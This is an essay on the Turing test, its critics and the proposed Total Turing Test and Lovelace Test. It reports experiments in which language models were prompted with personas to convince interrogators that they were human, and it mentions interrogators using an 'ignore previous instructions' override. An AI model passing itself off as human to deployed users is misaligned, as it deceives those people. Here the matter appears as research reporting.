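# Three tests proposed to replace Turing's: the Total Turing Test, the Lovelace Test and Winograd schemas

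## Turing's imitation game and the faults found in it

The Turing test judges a machine by its conversation. A person questions the machine through typed text, and the machine does well if that person cannot tell it from a human. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the imitation game, and it became the best-known test in artificial intelligence and one of the most disputed. Critics later designed the Total Turing Test (1991), the Lovelace Test (2001) and the Winograd Schema Challenge (2011) to replace it, each meant to repair a particular fault in the original.

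### The game and the forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a parlour game. He argued that settling the question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later versions replace the man and woman with a human and a machine, and the interrogator has to say which is the human.

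The witnesses answer in type, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal which is the machine. Turing wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin and did not want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty contests. The questions could cover almost any human pursuit. His samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess ending and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

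Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Manchester machine of his day could store about 165,000 binary digits.

Turing fixed no pass mark. That figure, often read as one, was his guess about the state of engineering in the year 2000. The nearest he came to a standard was the comparison with the man-and-woman game, and he never said how often interrogators go wrong in that game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* therefore treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable. Turing himself adjusted the test in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), where he replaced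 the lone interrogator with a jury that had to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end.

### Three complaints

The first complaint is that the game tests only words. Turing's screen hides the machine's looks, as he intended, but it also hides everything people do with their eyes and hands. The interrogator, he wrote, "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a witness can explain how to tie a shoelace without having to tie one. Turing argued that sustained questioning could still be a searching test. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet's writer why "a summer's day" works better than "a winter's day", and he doubted that anyone who read good answers would dismiss them as a simple trick. A critic can reply that good answers are still only words, and that the game doesn't show whether the machine connects them with summer, winter or anything else. In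 the famous version of this objection, John Searle's Chinese Room, a person answers in Chinese by following rules for symbols and understands none of it.

A second complaint is that the machine has to lie, while the human witness need only be honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a machine that refused to lie on moral grounds would fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. This alone does little to weaken Turing's claim that success in the game is good evidence of intelligence, because he never claimed that every intelligent thing would succeed. A more serious problem is that a program with little or no intelligence might succeed by trickery.

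The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, gave this worry some support. Hugh Loebner funded the annual competition to find the most human-seeming program. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist and one of the referees, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that ten judges conversed with six programs and two humans, each on a single topic announced beforehand. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", relied largely on repeating the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped, often ungrammatically. It won the contest, with five of the ten judges taking it for a human.

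Shieber credited the program's success mainly to its choice of topic. When a program's advertised subject is whimsy, a nonsensical reply counts as whimsical, so no reply can expose it. He traced the trick to PARRY, an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, since people expect evasion and non sequiturs from someone with paranoia. The philosopher Ned Block, another referee in Boston, had argued that a test of this kind measures the ability to fool people and is a poor guide to intelligence.

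The same contest illustrates the third complaint, that the result depends on the judges, the time and the rules. The organisers picked judges with "no special expertise in computer science", and people who had such expertise could readily spot the programs. Technical failures and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The rules also forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back, and then repeating a question several times, both of which would have broken the rule. Three judges classed Cynthia Clay, a human who talked about Shakespeare, as a computer, at least one of them reasoning that no human would know so much. Later Loebner contests lifted the limit on topics and varied the time allowed, which was five minutes in 2003,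 more than twenty in 2004, five in 2008 and up to twenty-five in 2010. No program ever won the larger prizes for being indistinguishable from a person, and the competition ended after 2019.

The argument over rules reached the newspapers in June 2014, when the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old boy. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said the age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Thirty judges held five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, and the organisers counted it as a pass if a machine convinced more than 30 percent of the judges that it was human. Goostman convinced ten judges, or 33 percent, and would have failed with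 nine.

In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. He was right, and the sample was too small to show even that the program had met the forecast. The program fooled ten of thirty judges, which is compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 51 percent. Weintraub's program had fooled a larger share of its judges twenty-three years earlier.

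### Large language models take the test

Programs like these pick out keywords and return stock phrases. The systems that have done well since then are large language models. Developers train a neural network on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. In conversation, the model builds a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far. Its manner depends heavily on the prompt, the written instructions that come before the conversation.

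Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, first tried a two-party form, in which each interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. This is easier for the machine than Turing's three-party game, because the interrogator cannot compare it directly with a person. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent of the time.

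Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran that version in two experiments and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. The first experiment used 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the second used 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and, after up to five minutes, had to say which witness was human. The two experiments produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

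The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt included the game's instructions and some recent news. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, they also tried a longer prompt that described the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. ELIZA and the older GPT-4o, without the persona, served as baselines. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 percent if interrogators guessed at random.

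| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score near 50 percent could mean that the interrogators were not paying attention. The experiment included ELIZA to rule that out, and interrogators in both groups identified it as the machine far more often than chance. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa did so only among the Prolific workers; the students picked it about as often as the real people.

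Turing's forecast looks modest compared with these figures. Even without the persona, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 64 percent of the time and LLaMa 62 percent, below his limit of 70 percent. But the undergraduates alone were right 72 and 74 percent of the time, above the limit. Whether the same program, with almost the same prompt, meets the forecast therefore depends on who asks the questions. This supports the third complaint with a reasonably large sample.

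The persona bears on the second, because it doubled GPT-4.5's score while supplying only a character to play and no new reasoning ability. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue in the published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), that GPT-4.5 still passed, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They add that simple tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because in each game the machine has to seem more human than an actual human. This seems right, since keeping up a character under open questioning takes a real command of language. It also separates GPT-4.5, which played 254 such games with the persona, from Weintraub's program, which never faced a test of that kind.

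But the persona helped the model pretend to be human. Cameron Jones, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, called the test "a game about lying for the models". Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and does not directly measure intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's style of language. One of their more accurate reasons was that a witness did not know something, so a model with broad general knowledge has to hide it, much as Turing's machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, the sort of move that the 1991 rule against guile would have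 barred.

Five minutes is short, and the 2026 paper includes a replication with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. In 396 games played by 205 new Prolific participants, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Prolific workers in the five-minute games had picked LLaMa 65 percent of the time and ELIZA 27 percent, so the extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat against both, but they still did not tell LLaMa from a person more often than chance. Nobody has yet reported how the models do over an hour or more, or against experts in catching them.

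Other formats give less lopsided results. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers showed people online discussions among several users, some real and some written by a language model. Participants picked out the human discussion 61 percent of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours, and collected 72,191 verdicts from human and machine judges.

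The three replacements all predate these results. Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test addresses the complaint that Turing tested only words by requiring a robot that can do everything people do in the world, including talking. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci devised the Lovelace Test in response to the complaint that Turing's test rewards fooling a judge. To pass, a machine must repeatably produce something that its own designer cannot explain. Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine originates nothing inspired this requirement. Hector Levesque's Winograd Schema Challenge removes the dependence on judges and their rules by replacing conversation with pronoun questions that have fixed right answers and seem to need common sense.

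## The Total Turing Test: a robot that can do everything people do

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a test that covered more than what people can type. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed that the candidate should be a robot. It has to do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, and people must be unable to tell its behaviour from a person's. Talking is part of that, so a robot that passed would also pass Turing's test. Harnad was already writing about "the Total Turing Test I've proposed" in a message of 22 November 1986 in the AIList Digest (1986), an electronic newsletter.

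The robot has to match the abilities of an ordinary person, not those of Newton or Bach. It does not have to look human. Harnad thought people used to the lovable robots of *Star Wars* were unlikely to count a machine's looks against it.

### Why the machine needs a body

Harnad's simplest reason for proposing the Total Turing Test is that people do far more than type. They recognise, pick up, use and describe the things in front of them. We credit other people with minds because they behave as we do, and Harnad saw no good reason to leave most of that behaviour out of the test.

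Harnad also wanted the test to weed out bad theories. He saw building such a machine as a way to explain the mind, but thought that too many mechanisms could produce a mere fragment of what people do. His example in the AIList Digest is the question "How much is 2 + 2?" A person answers "4", and so does a program that can do nothing except print "4" in response to that question. Each further ability that the same machine must have rules out more of these mechanisms. The 1991 paper compares this to physics, where anyone who had to account for only some motions of some objects could invent any number of wrong laws. Several rival models might still remain when a machine can do everything people do, but scientists in every field face that problem.

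The remaining reason concerns how words get their meaning. If you tried to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, each definition would lead only to more words you didn't know. You would need to learn what some of the words stand for in another way. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem, and he argues that people ground their first words by dealing with the things the words name. A machine that talks sensibly about the world would probably need to start the same way. He pointed out in support that many species act skilfully in the world without language, while he knew of none that had language without such skills. Evolution therefore produced the skills before language, but an engineer might not have to follow that order.

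### The Chinese Room and the seeing machine

Harnad's most disputed argument starts from the Chinese Room, which John Searle published in 1980. Suppose a computer can correspond in Chinese so well that nobody, even over a lifetime, can tell it from a Chinese pen pal. It only follows rules for answering symbols of one shape with symbols of another. Searle, who knows no Chinese, takes the computer's place and follows the same rules by hand. The replies are as good as before, yet he understands none of them. Since he is doing everything the computer did, he concludes that the computer didn't understand Chinese either.

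Many AI researchers replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can still say that the memorised program creates a second mind in his head that does understand it. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, grants that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched.

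Harnad thinks Searle is right about programs, and explains why the argument works. Ordinarily you cannot check whether something else has a mind, because you would have to be that thing. Programs are the exception. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, the hardware makes no difference, so Searle can run the program himself and report what it is like.

According to Harnad, Searle's argument doesn't work against a robot. A machine that behaves as if it sees must have sensors that turn light into something else, perhaps symbols. If Searle does the sensors' job himself by looking at the objects, he sees them. If he only works on the symbols the sensors produce, he isn't doing everything the machine does, so his failure to see proves nothing about whether the machine sees.

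Searle had already considered a robot in 1980. He imagined that some of the symbols reaching him came from a television camera and that some of those he sent out moved the robot's limbs. In his view the camera added nothing to understanding, because he would still be shuffling symbols that meant nothing to him. Harnad can reply that the man in the room has left out the camera, so the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand. The logic is sound, but it protects any machine with even a trivial sensor from Searle's argument.

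Current language models can describe a picture sent to them as a file, which is a string of numbers. Searle could work through those numbers by hand and produce the Chinese for "the cup is blue" without seeing a cup, so a model that describes pictures is still a pure program and still open to his argument. If an engineer wires a camera to the same program, Harnad's reasoning exempts the combination from Searle's argument, although the processing hasn't changed. Harnad expected that a machine able to pass would need sensing and action built into the way it handles symbols from the bottom up, not just a sensor added to a program. But that is a conjecture about engineering, and his argument doesn't establish it. At most, the argument shows that Searle cannot prove that a robot lacks understanding, which is no reason to think that the robot understands.

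The philosopher Larry Hauser offered Searle another reply in *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993). People with blindsight respond to things in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. Hauser suggested that Searle could do the sensors' job in the same way, turning light into symbols without consciously seeing anything. If blindsight counts as real seeing, Searle in the Chinese Room might likewise understand Chinese without being aware of it. If it doesn't, Searle has done everything the machine does without seeing, and the robot test is as vulnerable as the typed one.

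Harnad replied in 2001 that Searle's method works only on programs, because a program, unlike a body, stays the same whatever runs it. His reply also answers the point about blindsight, which he didn't discuss, because a blindsighted Searle would be using his own eyes and brain and so wouldn't be the robot. But a Searle who looks at the objects and sees them isn't the robot either. The claim that "he would in fact be seeing" therefore doesn't support Harnad's case, which rests entirely on the point that nobody can become someone else's body.

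### The ladder, and what no test can show

In *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, Harnad (1994) arranged the possible tests in a hierarchy, with Turing's as T2 and his own as T3. The 2001 paper gives the full hierarchy, in which the lowest level is labelled with a small "t" for "toy".

| Level | What the machine must match | Harnad's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | Too many wrong models would do |
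| T2 | Everything people can do by exchanging words | A pure program might pass without having a mind |
| T3 | Everything people can do in words and action | The right target |
| T4 | T3, plus the workings of the brain and body | May demand details that don't matter |
| T5 | T4, plus the same biological molecules | As for T4 |

From T2 upwards, the machine must be able to keep passing the test for a lifetime if need be. Harnad dismisses success on a single evening and regards fooling 70 percent of people once as scientifically meaningless.

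To show why he stops at T3, Harnad asks the reader to imagine having nine close friends for forty years, then learning that engineers built them all. Three of them match people only in what they do, three also have working parts that surgeons could swap with ours, and three consist of real biological molecules. Harnad asks which of them the reader could safely deprive of civil rights. He expects the answer to be none, and concludes that nothing above T3 matters to our judgement.

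But caution alone could explain that answer, since wrongly taking away a friend's rights is much worse than wrongly respecting them. In a footnote to the same paper, Harnad admits that most of us would also hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen pal who turned out to be a computer, even though he accepts Searle's argument that its program doesn't understand. Because the same intuition applies to a T2 machine, it cannot show that T3 is the right place to stop.

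Harnad admits that no level of the test can show that a mind is present. A robot that behaved exactly as we do would behave that way whether or not it felt anything, and the same is true of other people. Philosophers call this the other-minds problem. Physicists also infer things they cannot observe, but their theories would make wrong predictions if those things were left out, whereas a theory of behaviour predicts just as well without feelings. In 1991 Harnad accepted the consequence that there is "no evidence for me that anyone else but me has a mind".

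### Hauser and French on whether the upgrade is needed

Hauser thought this admission undermined the whole proposal, because if passing gives no evidence of a mind, the robot test cannot give better evidence than the typed one. He also saw a dilemma in the idea that language depends on robotic ability. If it does, anything that can really converse must already have that ability, and Turing's test is enough. If it doesn't, a machine's clumsiness with objects is not evidence about its command of language.

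Harnad replied that even if language does depend on robotic ability, anyone who wants to build a machine that talks has to work out the robotic part, and a robot gives its judges more chances to find a failure than a pen pal does. This is a fair answer to the dilemma, because a test that is redundant in principle can still be much better to use. He answered the point about evidence by saying that nothing could ever count as positive evidence of another's consciousness, but that failing to match a person might count as negative evidence.

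He can't treat failure as evidence against a mind without also treating success as evidence for one, which is most of what Hauser wanted. Suppose that before the test a machine has an even chance of having a mind and an even chance of passing. If failing would cut its chance of having a mind to 30 percent, passing has to raise it to 70, because the two results must average the original 50. This correction even helps the robot test, since its results can now be the better evidence.

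Hauser's objection about animals is harder to answer. We credit dogs and small children with wants and beliefs on far less evidence than either test requires, and he wrote that claiming the Total Turing Test merely makes our usual practice rigorous was "like calling a steam shovel a spade". A dog would fail the test, but Harnad, who believes that every animal with a nervous system has a mind, allows for a separate hierarchy of tests for each species. Failing the human test is then only weak evidence against a mind in anything that isn't meant to act like a human.

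The psychologist Robert French objected that typed questions can already test for bodily experience. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) gives the interrogator a list of odd questions. How good is "Flugly", from 1 to 10, as the name of a glamorous actress, or of a child's teddy bear? How good are dry leaves as a hiding place? How nice is the smell of a wet bath towel? Before the test, she puts the list to a large sample of people like the human witness. During the test, she identifies the human as the witness whose answers are closer to theirs.

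Some of French's questions are small experiments. In one, the witness presses both palms together, folds down the middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and tries to part the other fingertips pair by pair. The ring fingers won't separate. Another question is whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a mouthful of cold soup or a foot waking up after going to sleep. Everyone he asked compared it to the foot.

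French concluded that no machine could pass even the typed test unless it had lived a human life in something very like a human body. In his view, adding a robot test was like replacing a strength test that requires people to lift a 5,000-pound rock with one that requires 25 tonnes. He misread Harnad in thinking that a robot would fail at once if it didn't look human, but their views were close on the main point, that conversation depends on more than handling symbols. Harnad's 2001 paper doesn't answer French's objection to adding a robot test, but it cites his 1990 work to support the view that talking about real things draws on robotic ability. French agreed that symbols alone were probably not enough for building an intelligent machine, but thought they were enough for testing one.

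### What language models do to the argument

Both men assumed that only a body could supply the answers, but a language model can pick up such things from text. French remarked that no dictionary definition would mention that piles of dry leaves make marvellous hiding places for children. Children's stories do mention it, and people have written a great deal about how things smell and feel. French's own paper gives the answer to the finger puzzle. An interrogator who invents a new bodily experiment, or brings a profile of a thousand ratings, would still be a much harder opponent than the interrogators who made small talk in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

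In 1991 Harnad found it "hard to imagine" that a machine could chat coherently about the world "till doomsday" on hearsay alone. No machine has yet faced a test that lasts a lifetime, so his doubt stands as he worded it. But it has lost most of its force, because his own *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) is a long and mostly coherent conversation about meaning with GPT-4, which has no direct experience of the world. In it he says that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT can do. He denies that it understands, and he also denies that anyone understands how it does so well without understanding. The journal version (Harnad, 2025) suggests that part of the explanation may lie in regularities of language itself that show up only in enormous quantities of text.

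Harnad's case against ChatGPT's understanding is the old dictionary argument with numbers added. He and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They then looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone, which is the smallest set whose removal leaves no circles of definition. It contains about a thousand words, and a dictionary has many alternative sets of that size. Someone who has learned what the words in one such set stand for, by handling and sorting the things themselves, can in principle learn the rest from books, teachers or ChatGPT, because only the learner's words need grounding. According to Harnad, ChatGPT hasn't grounded any words, so no quantity of definitions will help it understand.

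Other writers dispute how much this matters. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that language models ground the meanings of their words and that their understanding is genuine. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) treats Turing's game as a test of language in use, and suggests that on this view grounding is no real problem for people or models. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree with Harnad on the main point but say that models avoid the problem without solving it, because they work on text that people have already given meaning.

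In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad writes that language models pass T2 by using "a superhuman database of crib notes". On his course blog, *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2025), he tells one student that models pass T2 by cheating, and later tells another that if they are cheating, they do not pass.

The charge is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. Harnad's ladder ranks machines by what they can do, and he wrote in the 2001 paper that "Function is the only empirical criterion." A student on the blog made much the same point. Harnad can fairly say that a system which needs nearly everything people have ever written tells us little about how a child learns to talk, and for him the purpose of the test is to help explain such things. That makes a language model a poor theory of human language, but it doesn't mean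 that the model has failed the test. If one did keep up a conversation for a lifetime, Harnad would have to fall back on his 2001 position that a pure program that passed T2 would have no mind, because of Searle's Chinese Room argument. Grounding would then no longer explain why machines can't talk like us, and the case for T3 would rest almost entirely on the Chinese Room.

### How far robots have got

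Robots are much further from T3 than language models are from T2. In 2001 Harnad classed every existing robot as t1 and judged them "closer to mud than even to mollusks" in what they could do. In 2025 he told a student on his course blog that cognitive science had still not come close to building a machine that passes T3.

A robot that does only one kind of work belongs at t1, along with chess programs, no matter how well it does that work. The Total Turing Test covers anything an ordinary person might do over a lifetime, among real objects and people who may be watching for mistakes, so it has no fixed list of tasks.

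Grounding may require much less than a T3 robot, as Harnad's own dictionary research suggests, though he still holds that it requires one. If a robot learned by trial and error to recognise and deal with the things named by a thousand well-chosen words, then on his account it could learn the other words from definitions. It could do this even if it lacked other human abilities, such as tying a shoelace.

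## The Lovelace Test: output its designer cannot explain

Harnad's tests rank machines by what they can do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci cared more about whether a machine's builders can explain what it does. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they complained that Turing's game encourages programmers to trick the judges. They named their replacement after Ada Lovelace, who wrote about computing a century before anyone built an electronic computer.

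### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

In 1843 Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing counted Lovelace's objection among those to thinking machines and gave several answers. He wrote that people who do original work cannot be certain it didn't grow out of something they were taught. He also answered the complaint that machines can never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians overlook such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

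Bringsjord and his co-authors called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They were right about the surprises Turing described, because a machine that surprises its owner through the owner's carelessness or a failed part hasn't originated anything. The encyclopedia answers on Turing's behalf that people originate something whenever they produce a new sentence that suits the occasion, so a conversation already tests for origination.

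Turing had a better answer later in the same paper. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes Lovelace's view look strange. He also wanted to admit machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had built them largely by experiment. This kind of ignorance, which doesn't come from haste, is close to what the Lovelace Test requires.

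### The definition, clause by clause

Bringsjord (2001), in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives two versions of the test. In the first, an artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if and only if:

1. A outputs o.
2. A's outputting o results from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or someone who has H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

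The second version keeps the first two clauses and changes the third to specify what counts as an explanation. An explanation must now draw on the agent's architecture (its overall design), its knowledge base (its store of facts) and its core functions (the main operations it performs on those facts). A passes if H cannot give such an explanation.

Bringsjord calls the scheme a meta-test that people can adapt to any field, because the output o can be a story, a proof or one side of a conversation. In his example, a designer named Jones creates a program that writes a beautiful story. The second clause rules out a lucky accident, and he takes it to imply that the program can write other stories just as impressive.

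The third clause gives the designer, H, plenty of time, to rule out surprises that come from haste, as Turing's did. H can take months, or even a year or two, though Bringsjord thinks longer than that would probably be unreasonable. H knows what is in the knowledge base and how the main functions work, and can freeze the program to inspect it. A scientist who followed every step of the design could take H's place.

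### OTTER and BRUTUS

To show what a successful explanation looks like, Bringsjord imagines that mathematicians have failed for decades to determine whether a certain formula follows from a certain set of axioms. Someone encodes the axioms and the negation of the formula for OTTER, a program that proves theorems by applying fixed rules of inference. OTTER derives a contradiction, which proves that the formula follows, and newspapers hail the machine as creative.

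OTTER still fails the test. Its knowledge base is the encoded problem, its architecture is a search procedure, and its core functions are the rules of inference. Someone who knows all three can explain how OTTER found the proof, and Bringsjord says he gives such explanations routinely. OTTER fails even if its designer could not have predicted the proof, because the designer can explain it afterward.

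Bringsjord's real-life counterpart is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune, settled it in 1996. Bringsjord credits OTTER, another of McCune's theorem provers, but the same kind of explanation applies to both programs.

The other failure is BRUTUS, Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own program for writing very short stories, which they spent years on. They wanted it to compete in a game where a person and a computer are each given the same
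 sentence, such as the opening of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and turn it into a story of about 500 words. BRUTUS could not rival first-rate authors, but some of its stories were rather interesting. One of its sentences reads "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns."

Research had suggested that bizarre material holds readers' attention, so the designers gave BRUTUS a rule for producing it. The rule calls for a noun phrase, a verb phrase, the word "like", a modifier marked as bizarre and a noun marked as an analogue of the first one. In "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns", "bleeding" comes from the list of bizarre modifiers and "suns" is the analogue of "eyes". Only "big" has no place in the rule as Bringsjord prints it. BRUTUS fails the test because Bringsjord traces the image to Ferrucci's work, even though a reader may find it inventive.

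### What counts as an explanation

The computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. On this argument, even a system that learns would fail, because its designer could work out what data it needed to produce the output.

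Being able to build something doesn't guarantee being able to explain it. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast does. Knowing which data a system needed also doesn't explain how it got from the data to the output. And the test's 2001 rules don't give the designer unlimited time to explain the output.

Bringsjord's remarks provide a better argument for the same conclusion. He says today's systems fail because their designers can imagine producing the output themselves, by manipulating symbols according to the program. But a person with enough time and paper could do that with any program, as the man in Searle's Chinese Room does. If that counts as explaining the output, every program fails by definition and running the test is pointless.

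The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the third clause for not specifying how detailed the explanation must be. Nobody can explain every detail of a long program's behaviour, such as why it printed 3.16 and not 3.17. If a sketch is enough (the computer took the input, processed it and gave an answer), people don't count as creative either, because the same sketch describes them.

Whether a language model passes the test depends on the level of explanation required. A language model has no handwritten rule like the one BRUTUS has for bleeding suns, only the billions of numbers that its training produced. Its developers can inspect all the numbers and repeat all the arithmetic, but this doesn't explain why the model compared someone's eyes to suns.

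Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features that stood for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which then ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This explains the line much more informatively than a list of multiplications would. But the researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small part of what the model was doing.

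If explaining an output means tracing how the model arrived at it, developers often can't do it, and language models often satisfy the third clause. Two years' work on a single line of output might change some of those verdicts. Dull outputs also pass, because no clause requires the output to be good, and a polite remark about the weather may be as hard to trace as a sonnet. The result would also depend on interpretability research. A model whose writing stayed the same could pass this year and fail next year because somebody had found a better way to trace how it works.

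If citing a language model's architecture and training data is enough to explain its output, no language model passes, however good its writing. A novelist would fail too if citing their brain and reading were enough to explain a novel.

### Bringsjord on machines that learn

In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord granted that deep-learning systems are black boxes and that their defenders could therefore say they meet one of his criteria. He answered that the functions these systems learn are relatively simple and that people already know them. People may not be able to follow how a self-driving car learned to stay in its lane, but they know what staying in a lane is. He argued similarly about the Go program AlphaGo, whose unconventional move against the champion Lee Sedol many people called creative. Perfect play in Go has an exact definition, so in his view the game is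 "absolutely not" difficult in principle.

That answer doesn't cover language models, for a reason Bringsjord himself gave. He contrasted Go with the novels of Flannery O'Connor, because nobody has an algorithm for producing sentences like hers. A program that learns to write fiction isn't approximating a function that anyone has written down.

He gave a stricter reading of the test, under which nothing passes, in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He required a remarkable artefact that nothing earlier anticipates, and an oath from everyone who knows the system that "we have no clue how the machine is doing this". The first requirement solves the problem of dull outputs, but someone must then judge what is remarkable, which the 2001 definition had avoided. Learned systems still didn't count, he said, because engineers set up the learning process and knew what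 data went into it.

In the same interview, Bringsjord doubted that a machine would ever pass with a full-length novel or with work at the frontiers of mathematics. He said "it's never happened" of the idea that AI systems might contribute to mathematics alongside people. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reported such a contribution the following year. It described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, a second program runs and scores them, and the best go back to the model as examples to improve on. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points someone can choose from a grid with several dimensions, and three positions along each, so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points,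 while the largest previously known had 496.

OTTER's designer can use its search procedure and rules of inference to explain both why its theorem is true and how the program found the proof. FunSearch's loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs is just as easy to explain, and a mathematician can read the winning program to see how it builds the set. But neither this nor a description of the language model's architecture and training data explains why the model wrote those particular lines. If explaining an output means tracing how it was produced, FunSearch is a better candidate than OTTER for passing the test. Bringsjord could reply that engineers set up the search and the scoring, but that reading again makes the test impossible to pass.

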